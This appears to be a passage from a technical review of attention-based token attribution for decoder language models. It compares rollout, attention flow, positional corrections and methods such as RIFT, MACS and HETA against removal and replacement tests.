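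However, zeroing the last token's embedding has the same drawback as deleting "cabinets" from the end of the prompt, so part of the effect at late positions may have more to do with grammar than with the choice being explained. Replacing a token with a plausible alternative can have effects that depend much less on position.

A realistic average also doesn't make the map for one prompt informative. The ALiBi rollouts match the average profile well, but they don't depend on content. Apart from small differences in λ, they would give every prompt of the same length the same scores, so they contain no information about which word mattered in a particular sentence.

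Standard rollout also gives the last token a fixed share, regardless of the prompt or the attention pattern. In the two-layer rollout for "The key to the cabinets", "cabinets" scores 0.36, of which 0.25 comes from the path that uses the residual connection in both layers. Only the remaining 0.11 depends on attention from "cabinets" to itself.

### Finding the cause in a single prompt

A few extra runs can often separate the causes, because they respond to different changes. The target in the table is the choice between "is" and "are".

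| Possible source of the late weight | Change to make | Expected result if this is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Residual path | Subtract the paths that never pass through attention | The last token's score drops sharply, and the other scores stay the same |
| Attention to itself | Set this attention to zero in the rollout and rescale the rows | The last token's score drops further |
| Preference for nearby positions | Add neutral text before the point of prediction | The weight moves to the added text |
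| Content of the late word | Replace "cabinets" with "cabinet" | The difference between the logits of "is" and "are" changes |
| Summary of earlier words | Replace "key" with "keys", with and without attention from the last position to "to" and "the" | Blocking that attention reduces the effect of the replacement |

The first two changes affect only the calculation, so they can show where a score came from but not whether the token influenced the model. The other three require running the model again. Added text must leave the question intact, which is easier with a long document than with a five-word prompt. Adding text also can't separate the effect of the positional encoding from that of the mask, since both favour nearby tokens.

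More than one result can be positive. If replacing "cabinets" changes the logits only slightly and most of its score comes from the residual path, the word influenced the prediction, but much less than its rank in the map suggests. Blocking attention also needs care, because the softmax redistributes the blocked share to the remaining tokens. If "key" is among them, the last position may attend to it directly and compensate for the lost summary.

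## Correcting the scores for position

Abnar and Zuidema recommended normalising by the receptive field of attention before applying rollout or flow to a decoder, but they gave no formula. Two simple formulas fit their description, and they give different scores even when attention has no preference for any token.

### Normalising by receptive field

Under a causal mask, the receptive field of position i contains i tokens. In a text of n tokens, n − j + 1 rows can attend to token j. The table applies both counts to the earlier example of four tokens with uniform attention.

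| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | 2.083 | 1.083 | 0.583 | 0.250 |
| Divided by the number of rows that see the token | 0.521 | 0.361 | 0.292 | 0.250 |
| The same, after multiplying row i by i | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing alone still leaves token 1 with about twice the score of token 4. All of row 1's weight falls on token 1, and row 2's weight is split between only two tokens, so early tokens get large weights from short rows. Multiplying row i by i measures each weight relative to an equal share, 1/i, and removes this advantage as well.

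This is enough for column averages in one layer. But an explanation of a single prediction uses only one row, where multiplying by i changes every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. To affect the relative scores in that row, the correction has to be applied to every layer's matrix before rollout multiplies them. With uniform attention, it turns every allowed entry into 1, so the product counts the routes between tokens. Over two layers, the four tokens then get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total, compared with 52%, 27%, 15% and 6% without the correction. The bias toward early tokens is smaller, but it still grows with depth.

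We could instead divide each column by the number of rows that see it and then rescale the rows to sum to one. The last row of rollout becomes:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The same correction favours the last token in one layer, nearly evens out the scores across two layers, and favours the first token across three. A normaliser that works at one depth can therefore fail at another.

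### Attention flow for decoders

Metzger and colleagues proposed a formula to correct attention flow for position. Their decoder graph has a node for every token at the input and after each layer. An edge leads from token j to token k in the next layer if k is at or after j, and its capacity is k's attention to j, averaged over heads. To explain the token at position n, they follow the off-by-one rule and end the flow at the top node of position n − 1.

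They also require what they call positional independence. If every edge has the same capacity c, the normalised score should be c for every source token. To achieve this for a source at position m, they divide the maximum flow by

1 + (O − (n − m)) − m

where O is the number of tokens. But m cancels out, leaving 1 + O − n. This divisor is the same for every source, so it can't change the ranking of the tokens.

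The proof by Jin and colleagues for equal capacities shows that the divisor should be n − m, because with at least two layers the flow from position m to position n − 1 is c(n − m). For example, if there are five tokens, the model is predicting the fifth, and the flow starts at the second, the flow is 3c but the printed divisor is 1. The printed divisor also shrinks as n grows, while the flow increases, so dividing by it widens the differences between predictions that the correction was meant to remove. The formula may be a misprint.

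Dividing by n − m also works for uniform softmax attention without residual connections. With readout position 4, the flows are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the corrected scores are all 0.25. With six layers and the usual residual share of one half, the flows are 1, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.625. The corrected scores are then 0.25, 0.29, 0.38 and 0.63, so the division overcorrects and favours the last token.

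Dividing the scores can't restore information that the flow has lost. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model, the flow reaches the limit set by the top layer, so the difference between two neighbouring tokens' flows is just the top-layer weight on the earlier token, and lower layers don't affect the scores.

In GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a conversational model, Metzger and colleagues found that the first token contributed most to the flow whatever the input. They suggested that this might be useful for DialoGPT because its training data came from Reddit, where many conversations use very short sentences. The causal mask and attention sinks are a simpler explanation, since they also apply to GPT-2. Changes in the flow between predictions were more informative. When GPT-2 continued "My name is John, my profession is", the flow shifted heavily toward "profession" when the model produced "doctor".

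The Shapley-value argument doesn't help in choosing a normaliser. Metzger and colleagues object to the proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky. They also note that a single maximum flow may treat two equally connected tokens unequally, which would break the symmetry that Shapley values require. But their own scores are Shapley values by construction and would remain so with any divisor, including one that left a strong position bias.

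### Subtracting or dividing by a baseline

A more general correction compares each score with the score that a token at the same position would get if content didn't matter. For rollout, we can compute this baseline by multiplying uniform attention matrices, using the same depth and mixing coefficient. Dividing each score by the baseline gives every token a score of 1 when attention is uniform, at any depth.

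The earlier two-layer example with an attention sink shows the effect:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout with a sink | 0.910 | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Ratio | 1.75 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Before the correction, token 2 scored 5.5 times as much as token 4, although the last position attended to them equally in both layers. After the correction, token 2 scores only 1.3 times as much. The sink still stands out, as it should, because its weight isn't an effect of the mask alone.

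Division becomes unreliable when the baseline is tiny. After six layers of uniform attention without residual connections, token 4's baseline is 0.0002. Adding 0.001 to its rollout score would raise its ratio by about 4, while adding the same amount to token 1's score would raise that token's ratio by about 0.001.

A uniform baseline also doesn't correct for position biases that the model has learned. *Found in the Middle* (2024) models the attention to a document as its relevance plus a bias that depends on its place in the prompt. It estimates the bias by putting the same dummy document in each place, then subtracts the dummy's attention from that of the real document in the same place. Ranking documents by the difference worked much better than ranking them by raw attention.

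*Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) adds up the attention from the query to each document across layers and heads, then subtracts the result for the same documents with the query "N/A". Because the query comes after the documents, the second pass can reuse their stored keys and values. The method also discards tokens with abnormally negative corrected scores, since the "N/A" scores are strongly biased toward punctuation and other meaningless tokens.

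A simple way to check such a correction is to reorder the text. If the correction has removed the effect of position, a document should get roughly the same score wherever it appears. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) puts the documents in five different orders and measures how well the scores agree between orders.

Subtracting the baseline and dividing by it can produce different rankings. For example, the first document might receive 0.40 of the attention against a baseline of 0.25, and a middle document 0.12 against 0.04. The first document then has the larger difference (0.15 versus 0.08), but the middle one has the larger ratio (3 versus 1.6). The additive model in *Found in the Middle* supports subtraction, whereas rollout's multiplied weights fit division better.

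All these baselines can remove real influence as well as bias. Measured influence is often higher at the start and end of a prompt than in the middle, so late tokens may score highly partly because the model relies on them. A corrected score shows whether a token received more attention than usual for its position, not how much it contributed. Correcting with an "N/A" query also removes attention to text that matters for every query, such as a warning that applies to the whole document. The original scores are therefore worth showing next to the corrected ones.

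Another method, FlowTracer, changes the attention graph itself. Introduced in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), it assigns credit to tokens during reinforcement learning. It keeps only the paths that reach the answer and rescales each token's outgoing weights to sum to one. The paper proves that intermediate tokens then pass on exactly as much influence as they receive, and concludes that this eliminates bias caused by the graph's shape.

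That conclusion holds when all the raw weights are equal. For flow from token 1 to token 4, the standard form of this reweighting then sends the same amount through tokens 2 and 3. With uniform causal attention, however, token 2 carries 0.33 and token 3 carries 0.25. The reweighting corrects for the number of routes, but early tokens still carry more flow because the weights in short rows are larger.

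### Dropping attention sinks

Removing the first token from the map is easier than estimating a baseline. In its main experiments, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* excludes the begin-of-text marker and other template tokens from its attribution scores, but keeps ordinary punctuation and stop words because they may contribute to the model's reasoning.

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses a milder correction. The method trains a model on preferred and rejected responses, weighting the response tokens by attention. If a response is long enough, the method resets its first K tokens to the average weight, 1/|y|, where |y| is the response's length, and rescales the other weights so that the total is one. In a ten-token response with K = 1, a first-token weight of 0.6 would drop to 0.1, and the other weights would grow by a factor of 2.25. The paper justifies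 the reset by manual inspection, which suggested that the initial tokens were mostly unimportant starting phrases, though this would not hold for a response that begins with "No".

Dropping or resetting the first token doesn't correct the tilt among the others, as the two-layer sink example showed. Removing token 1 from every layer and rescaling the rows before multiplying leaves the remaining tokens' shares exactly the same. Token 2 can then attend only to itself, so it becomes the new first token and collects weight in the same way.

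Sinks can also occur after the start of the sequence. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) counts a token as a sink if it receives more than a chosen multiple of the average attention. Besides the initial token, it found full stops, colons and line breaks that often met this definition.

Removing all of these is riskier than removing a begin-of-text marker. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that the state at a full stop summarises the preceding sentence, as Wang and colleagues suspected. Deleting the full stop from the map can therefore hide how that sentence influenced the answer.

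### Using fewer layers

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* showed that the bias toward the start of the sequence grows with depth, so another option is to stop the rollout early. In the two smaller Qwen3 models that Jin and colleagues studied, rollout's correlation with nearness to the readout position fell from 0.59 over two layers to −0.66 over all 28, so it crosses zero somewhere in between.

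That depth isn't necessarily the best place to stop. A rollout over the first eight layers describes the state at the readout position after layer 8, not the final prediction. In these models, the strongest route from the answer in the prompt usually reached the readout position at layer 20. Jin and colleagues haven't confirmed with an intervention that the model reads the answer there, but if it does, a rollout that stops earlier will miss the most important step.

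A shallow graph can also have a strong position bias. In a four-layer model trained on similar tasks, effective resistance had a correlation of −0.89 with nearness when the graph's edges came from attention, but only −0.16 when they came from the measured sensitivity of each layer's outputs to its inputs. The attention graph spread its weight over more routes than the sensitivity graph did. Cutting layers can reduce the number of routes without making the remaining weights more accurate.

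### Reading the same row in every layer

MACS (Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score), the method that Lan and colleagues introduced, avoids adding up routes. It reads only the readout position's attention in each layer, so a token gets no extra credit for reaching the prediction through many other positions. For each prompt token i, it works as follows:

1. Take the row of the position that predicts the next token, and spread any attention to earlier response tokens evenly over the prompt.
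2. In each layer l, keep the largest weight that any head gives to token i. Call it aₗᵢ.
3. Add a floor: mₗᵢ = 0.8aₗᵢ + 0.2.
4. Multiply the results over all layers.
5. Subtract the mean of the prompt tokens' scores and divide by their standard deviation.

Multiplying across layers gives higher scores to tokens that receive consistent attention. Over three layers, a token with a weight of 0.4 in each scores 0.52³ = 0.14 before the last step. A token with weights of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1 has the same average but scores only 0.08. The floor prevents a single layer with no attention from reducing the score to zero.

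The differences become extreme in a deep model. Over 32 layers, a token with a weight of 0.5 in every layer scores nearly a hundred times as much as one with 0.4. This helps explain why, when Lan and colleagues applied MACS to images, it produced small, sharp peaks that often marked only part of the relevant object.

For text, the table shows the earlier answer-ranking results for Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 is perfect, alongside a second quality measure, the masking gap. To measure it, the researchers block attention to the lowest-scoring tokens and, separately, to the highest-scoring ones, up to 20% of the passage each time. The gap is the difference in how much of the original response survives, and a larger gap is better. The cost columns come from a separate summarisation test and show the change from ordinary generation.

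| Method | Answer ranking | Masking gap (ROUGE-L) | Peak memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | +11% | −23% |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | +33% | −53% |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | +1% | −78% |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | +62% | −59% |
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 | – | – |

AtMan changes the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect. The figures for AtMan's and rollout's resource use include only the examples that they completed without running out of memory or taking too long.

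MACS roughly matched AttnLRP on the masking test while using fewer computing resources. Its answer-ranking scores are upper limits, but so are rollout's, so this doesn't explain the gap between MACS and rollout.

The ablations suggest that staying in the readout row is a likely reason for that gap. When MACS averaged over heads, as rollout does, instead of taking the maximum, it still scored 0.570 on answer ranking, far better than rollout. Removing the floor lowered the score to 0.546, while removing the redistribution in step 1 made almost no difference (0.600).

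MACS doesn't correct for attention sinks. It gives a high score to any token that receives a large weight in every layer, whether or not the token matters. The tests ranked only the words of the passage, which excluded the most likely sinks by leaving out special tokens and instructions. They also had no position-only baseline to show how much of the remaining ranking came from where the words were.

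### Following only the strongest route

RIFT (Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers), which Jin and colleagues published in October 2026, allows influence to pass through other positions but counts only the best route. It starts from the same graph as rollout, in which each edge has the weight c = ½(attention + identity). The resistance of an edge is 1/c, and the resistance of a route is the sum of its edges' resistances. A token's score is one divided by the smallest resistance of any route from it to the readout position.

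When every edge has the same weight c, every route through L layers has a resistance of L/c, so every token scores c/L regardless of how many routes it has. RIFT therefore meets the requirement of positional independence, up to a constant factor, without a divisor.

Finding the best route is a shortest-path problem. Let B_l(j) be the smallest resistance from position j after layer l to the readout position t after the last layer, L. The algorithm starts at the top, with B_L(t) = 0 and every other B_L infinite, and works down:

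B_l₋₁(j) = minimum over i ≥ j of [1/c_l(i, j) + B_l(i)]

The score of source token s is 1/B₀(s). One pass down the layers gives the scores for all source tokens, and the computation required grows with the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens.

Applied to the earlier two-layer example, "key to cabinets", the calculation gives these results:

| Source | Best route | Resistance | RIFT | Rollout |
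|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | Moves to "cabinets" in layer 1 | 1/0.25 + 1/0.60 = 5.67 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| to | Moves to "cabinets" in layer 2 | 1/0.65 + 1/0.25 = 5.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| cabinets | Stays in place | 1/0.65 + 1/0.60 = 3.21 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

Rollout adds up three routes for "key", while RIFT keeps one. With RIFT, "cabinets" comes first by a wide margin because the route from it never changes position. Staying in place adds between 1 and 2 to a route's length per layer, whereas moving to another position through an attention weight a adds 2/a.

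In a 28-layer model where each step in place counts as 2, the readout token would score 1/56, or 0.018. A token that the readout position attends to once would score 0.014 if the attention weight were 0.1, and 0.004 if it were 0.01. So RIFT gives the readout token a built-in advantage, much as rollout does through the residual connection.

The first token has an advantage too. It attends only to itself, so its penalty for staying in place is only 1 per layer. If the readout position gave the first token 70% of its attention in layer 20, the first token would score 0.026 and rank above the readout token. RIFT removes the advantage of having many routes, but a strong attention sink can still rank first.

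### How RIFT performed

Jin and colleagues tested RIFT on three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, using 576 prompts not used to develop the method. In 448 prompts, the model had to look up a single letter in a list of invented records such as "river: M". Some tasks required two lookups, and others required the first of two conflicting values. The other 128 prompts contained questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by one word from the paragraph.

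For each prompt, they chose 12 words and replaced each one twice with a random word or letter of a similar kind. In the lookup tasks, they measured how much each replacement changed the difference between the answer's logit and the logit of a letter that never appeared as a value. For Wikipedia, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability. They then correlated the average size of each word's two changes with each method's scores. The table shows the mean Spearman correlation for each task.

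| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Nearness | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two lookups | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Across the nine sets of 64 prompts, RIFT's correlations ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, and none of the three baselines exceeded 0.37 on any set. Nearness did well on the two-lookup task because the relevant records came right before the question. Two random replacements of the same word agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71, so some of the remaining error comes from measurement noise.

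The researchers had expected effective resistance to work, but in an exploratory phase they found that the strongest route predicted the effects much better. They then fixed the code and the decision rule before measuring the effects on the new prompts, so RIFT's better result is unlikely to come from trying many scores and reporting the best.

Much of RIFT's success comes from separating relevant records from irrelevant ones. In the lookup tasks, a simple label marking the relevant records correlated with the effects at 0.65 to 0.70, better than RIFT did. Among words outside those records, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although their effects were small and noisy. On Wikipedia, RIFT did better than a label marking the answer and the words shared with the question (0.68 and 0.67 for the two models, against 0.61 and 0.60). It also ranked the answer word first in 115 of the 128 prompts.

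In each set, the best route from the token containing the answer went directly to the readout position in 94% to 100% of the prompts. This suggests a simpler score for each token, which is the largest head-averaged weight that the readout position gives it in any layer. This score came fairly close to RIFT, doing worse by 0.03 to 0.20 depending on the set. Another single-route score, which uses only the weakest edge on the best path, tied with RIFT on four of the nine sets. So the main gain seems to come from avoiding the sum over routes, and less from the particular formula for resistance.

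RIFT scored a whole prompt in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds once the attention weights were available. Replacing every token took 4.4 seconds per prompt on Qwen3-1.7B and 11.4 seconds on Llama. Over all 28 layers, RIFT's scores had a correlation of 0.14 with nearness, compared with −0.66 for rollout's.

The evidence covers a narrow range of conditions. The prompts had at most 307 tokens, every answer was a single token, and no model had more than 4 billion parameters. The Wikipedia test included only questions that the models answered correctly. The effects of replacement were almost unrelated to position in these prompts, which puts any score with a strong position bias at a disadvantage. When Jin and colleagues used gradients instead of replacements, rollout matched or beat RIFT on two of the seven lookup sets.

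The experiment compared RIFT with standard rollout and flow, without correcting either for position. Dividing rollout by a uniform baseline, or using mixing coefficients measured from the model, might narrow the gap, but it included neither method.

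## Tests of attention scores against removing or replacing text

Rollout predicted the effects of replacing words much better in some of the RIFT experiments than in others. In another study, rollout ranked ninth of ten methods on one dataset and second on another. Some of this variation comes from the models and tasks, and some from how researchers build the tests.

### Running a test on a decoder

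A typical test has four steps:

1. Generate a response to the full prompt and save its tokens.
2. Remove or replace part of the prompt.
3. Run the model once over the changed prompt followed by the saved response, and add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens.
4. Repeat this for other parts of the prompt, and compare the changes in log-probability with the attribution scores.

Step 3 keeps the response fixed. If the model wrote a new response, a single different word near the start could change the rest, and the two responses would be hard to compare. But a fixed response can also hide influence. In the earlier apple example, the total stays in place after we remove one of the numbers used to calculate it.

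Deleting a 100-token passage also moves everything before it 100 tokens closer to the answer, which can matter in a model that favours nearby text. A replacement of the same length avoids this, but its words have effects of their own, so one replacement per passage isn't enough.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes text that caused a statement from text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and gets a fact wrong, that sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it. A method can do well on removal tests, which measure causes, and badly on tests that use labels for where the correct answer appears, which measure support, or the reverse.

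### When the relevant text is always last

Suppose a prompt contains four passages followed by a question. Removing the passage with the answer lowers the log-probability of the response by 4, and removing any other passage lowers it by 0.2. The test removes the passage that each attribution method scores highest and averages the drop in log-probability over many prompts.

| Passage that the method ranks first | Answer always in the last passage | Answer equally often in each passage |
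|---|---|---|
| The one with the answer | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The last one | 4.0 | 1.15 |
| The first one | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| A random one | 1.15 | 1.15 |

If the answer is always last, a score that only measures recency does as well as a perfect one, while a score that only measures primacy does worse than chance, although both contain equally little information about the text. Varying the answer's position removes both effects.

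### Attention compared with a model fitted to deletions

To score the sentences of a context, ContextCite deletes random subsets of them, records the probability p of the original response each time, and fits a linear regression that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences remain. The regression sets most weights to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. The remaining weights are the scores. In one example, 32 of these deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

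Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with attention on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summaries. They scored each sentence of the response separately, using the top-k drop and the correlation between predicted and actual effects of random deletions. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. They listed rollout, which traces attention back through the layers, among additional baselines they had found less effective, and ContextCite beat it on every model and dataset they tried. So rollout showed no visible advantage over averaging attention in these models.

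ContextCite has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from the same kind of deletions that the test uses, while attention scores are computed without any deletions. Deleting one sentence at a time measures the top-1 drop directly, so no method can beat it on that metric. However, it requires one run per sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one of the datasets averaged 166 sentences.

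On another question-answering dataset, ContextCite's predicted deletion effects correlated less strongly with the actual effects for single words than for sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a response may depend on many words at once, or that words may depend on each other too strongly for a sum of separate scores to capture their effects. Both problems would affect any token-level attention map, however good its weights are.

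### HETA and its comparison with rollout

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, designed a method specifically for decoders. It combines three quantities for each token i:

- Mᵢ is a form of rollout that multiplies each token's attention score by the size of its value vector. The M values of all tokens sum to one.
- Sᵢ measures the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. It can be large even where the gradient is zero.
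- Iᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the token, which measures how much masking the token changes the prediction.

The score is

Mᵢ (βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

with β and γ both set to 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose two tokens have the same curvature of 0.4 and the same masking effect of 1.0, but M is 0.20 for one and 0.01 for the other. Their scores are 0.14 and 0.007. Any tilt that rollout has toward early tokens therefore carries over into HETA in full.

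The curvature term pairs each token only with itself, so it doesn't measure interactions between tokens. As written, the rollout formula ends at the target token's position, one row after the position that predicts it.

Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods using Soft-NC, a softened removal test. Soft-NC randomly sets token embeddings to zero, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be zeroed, and measures how much the model's output distribution changes. A larger change is better. The LongRA dataset tests whether a model links related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo" across distracting sentences, TellMeWhy contains questions about characters' motives, and WikiBio requires the model to continue a biography.

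| Model | Method | LongRA | TellMeWhy | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rollout | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 |
| GPT-J 6B | Integrated gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| GPT-J 6B | HETA | 10.3 | 9.2 | 3.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Rollout | −1.48 | −1.48 | −1.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Integrated gradients | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | HETA | 9.9 | 8.6 | 3.70 |

HETA leads by a wide margin in every comparison. One reason is that its third component is a masking measurement, so the test partly compares one masking measurement with another. Rollout ranks ninth out of ten on the first two datasets with GPT-J but second on WikiBio. The Llama results are hard to interpret because the same value surprisingly appears on three unrelated datasets, and because they include negative values, which the usual definition of Soft-NC doesn't allow.

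The researchers also built a dataset of 2,000 prompts, each with a story passage, then a passage that answers a science question, then the question. They subtracted the attribution on the story from the attribution on the relevant words of the science passage. Rollout scored between −0.39 and −0.52 on four models, and HETA between 4.25 and 5.10. If the scores are non-negative and total one, as the paper's definition implies, this difference can't exceed 1, so HETA's figures must be on a different scale.

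The signs are still informative, but the science passage always came second, so a score that favours late tokens would do well on this dataset and one that favours early tokens would do badly, whatever the passages contained. Rollout's drift toward the start in a deep model would produce the negative results it got. Swapping the two passages in half of the prompts would show how much of the gap comes from position.

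Pramanik and colleagues found that HETA got worse on GPT-J when they removed M, the weighted rollout, or gave every token the same M. So M adds something to the other two components, at least on these tests, though some of that gain could again come from position.

### Scores as irrelevant text grows

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a made-up password in a long irrelevant text, with general instructions before the text and a question about the password after it. After checking that the model answered correctly, they attributed the answer token to the input tokens and computed the hit ratio, the share of the total score that fell on the instructions, the password sentence and the question.

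All seven existing methods tested on Llama-2-7B, including rollout, performed much worse as the text grew longer. The table shows hit ratios, in percent, for some of the methods on Mistral-7B. ABO (attention bias optimization) is the paper's own method.

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
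| AtMan | 20.2 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| AT2 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

Much of the drop occurs because longer prompts contain more irrelevant tokens. A 10,000-token prompt with 72 relevant tokens has 9,928 irrelevant ones. Even if each relevant token scored 50 times as much as each irrelevant one, the hit ratio would be only 27%, although the ranking would be perfect. AT2's hit ratio was 2.8 times what equal scores would give at 1,000 tokens and 7.8 times at 10,000, so it improved with length by this measure. The test therefore shows that small scores on irrelevant text add up, but not that the rankings get worse.

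A bigger problem is that the hit ratio counts the beginning and end of the prompt as relevant. A score that halves with every 10 tokens of distance from the end would put 75% of its total on a final 20-token question, at any prompt length. A score that put everything on the first token would get 100%. Both would beat every method in the table without indicating where the password is.

This makes rollout's low hit ratio puzzling. If rollout had collapsed onto the first token, as the theory predicts for a deep model with attention sinks, most of its weight would have counted as correct. The calculation may have left out the begin-of-text marker, which could explain the low ratio. Reporting the share on the password sentence alone would avoid both problems.

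Zhang and colleagues also tested the scores by deleting the lowest-scoring tokens and having the model answer questions from the rest. On Qwen3-14B with 95% of the tokens deleted, accuracy was 51.2% with ABO, 36.2% with AT2 and 10.1% with the gradient norm. This is better evidence than the hit ratio, because the remaining tokens must contain enough information to answer the question. But the test measures whether those tokens are useful, and doesn't show that the model relied on them in the full prompt.

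ABO itself doesn't read the model's attention weights. It adds a bias αᵢ to every attention score for token i, in all heads and layers, and adjusts the biases over 50 to 200 steps to minimise

−log p(target) + λ Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

Here λ is the strength of a penalty, not the mixing coefficient, and σ is the sigmoid function, which keeps each term between 0 and 1. The penalty discourages large biases on tokens that don't help, and the final biases are the scores.

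These scores show where extra attention would make the target more likely, which isn't always the text the model used to produce its answer. In one arithmetic problem, a model didn't use the word "remaining" and answered 55%. With more attention on that word, it gave the correct answer, 60%. If we used ABO to explain "60", "remaining" could score highly even though the model didn't use it originally.

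### Removing equal amounts of text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in Soft-NC and its companion, Soft-NS. Soft-NC removes each token with a probability equal to its score, and is higher when the output changes more. Soft-NS keeps each token with that probability, and is higher when the output changes less. If a method gives every token a score of 1, Soft-NC removes the whole prompt and Soft-NS keeps all of it. The method therefore gets 1 on both, the maximum for Soft-NS, without distinguishing between tokens.

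Less extreme methods have the same problem. Suppose method A gives four tokens scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and method B gives them 0.4, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Both rank the same token first, but Soft-NC removes an average of 2 tokens for A and only 0.6 for B. The change will usually be larger for A simply because Soft-NC removes more tokens.

The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that their average equals a target π. With π at 0.5, a power of about 0.32 turns B's scores into 0.75, 0.48, 0.38 and 0.38. Their order is the same, but both methods now remove two tokens on average. Repeating this for values of π from 0 to 1 gives a curve for each method, and the area under the curve summarises the result.

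On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well on the corrected Soft-NC, but no method was clearly best on the corrected Soft-NS. A method can therefore be good at finding text whose removal changes the output without finding a small set of tokens that is enough to reproduce it.

HETA's large lead comes from tests without this correction, so differences in average score may account for part of it. The correction also doesn't remove the advantage of methods that favour late tokens, because setting the last token's embedding to zero can disrupt the grammar of the continuation whatever the value of π.

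Huang and Chan also distinguish two ways to run the test. In one, the model recomputes its attention after the change, so it can draw on other text that contains the same information. In the other, the attention weights keep their original values, and only the content of the changed tokens differs. Rollout uses the original weights, so keeping them fixed comes closer to testing what rollout is meant to measure. Only the version with recomputed attention shows what would happen if a sentence were missing.

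### Changing attention directly

Another way to test attention is to increase it and see whether the output changes. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) did this for articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they call function tokens. They added a constant of up to 2 to the attention scores for these tokens in every head and layer.

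At the highest setting, mean attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. The changes did not improve predictions in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. Llama-3.2-3B showed early signs of harm, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through the information in their states, not through the attention they receive.

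That conclusion goes too far, because a token's state can affect other positions only through attention. The experiment shows that extra attention to these tokens didn't help, but the tokens may already have been getting enough. Testing whether the original attention mattered would require reducing it. The change was also modest. A constant of 2 multiplies a token's weight relative to an unbiased token by 7.4, but all the function tokens got the same boost and competed with one another. The researchers measured effects on predictions at distances of 40 to 90 tokens but confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five. They used only two random seeds for each Llama model.

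Another experiment replaced function tokens with line breaks and compared the damage with that from replacing the same number of content words. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing content words at 16 of 21 distances, but in Llama-3.2-1B it never did. Replacing punctuation almost never did more damage in any of the three models tested. High attention to a full stop alone therefore does not show that it matters more than the words around it, at least in models of this size.

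Dangal and Shakya also measured how quickly attention falls with distance. At 50 tokens back, it was 90% lower than at 5 tokens in GPT-2, 85% lower in Llama-3.2-1B and 79% lower in OPT-1.3B. The rate of decline did not predict which models did better in a separate test of recalling one of four invented facts. Average attention can therefore fall steeply with distance without indicating how well a model uses earlier tokens.

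### Why results disagree

Zhang and colleagues got a different result when they biased attention toward particular content. They gave a model three conflicting passwords, and it favoured the first. As they increased attention to the second, its probability rose from about 14% to 40%, and the model switched to that answer. This is consistent with the function-token study, because moving attention from one password to another changes which answer the model reads, whereas adding attention to every "the" and comma brings in little new information.

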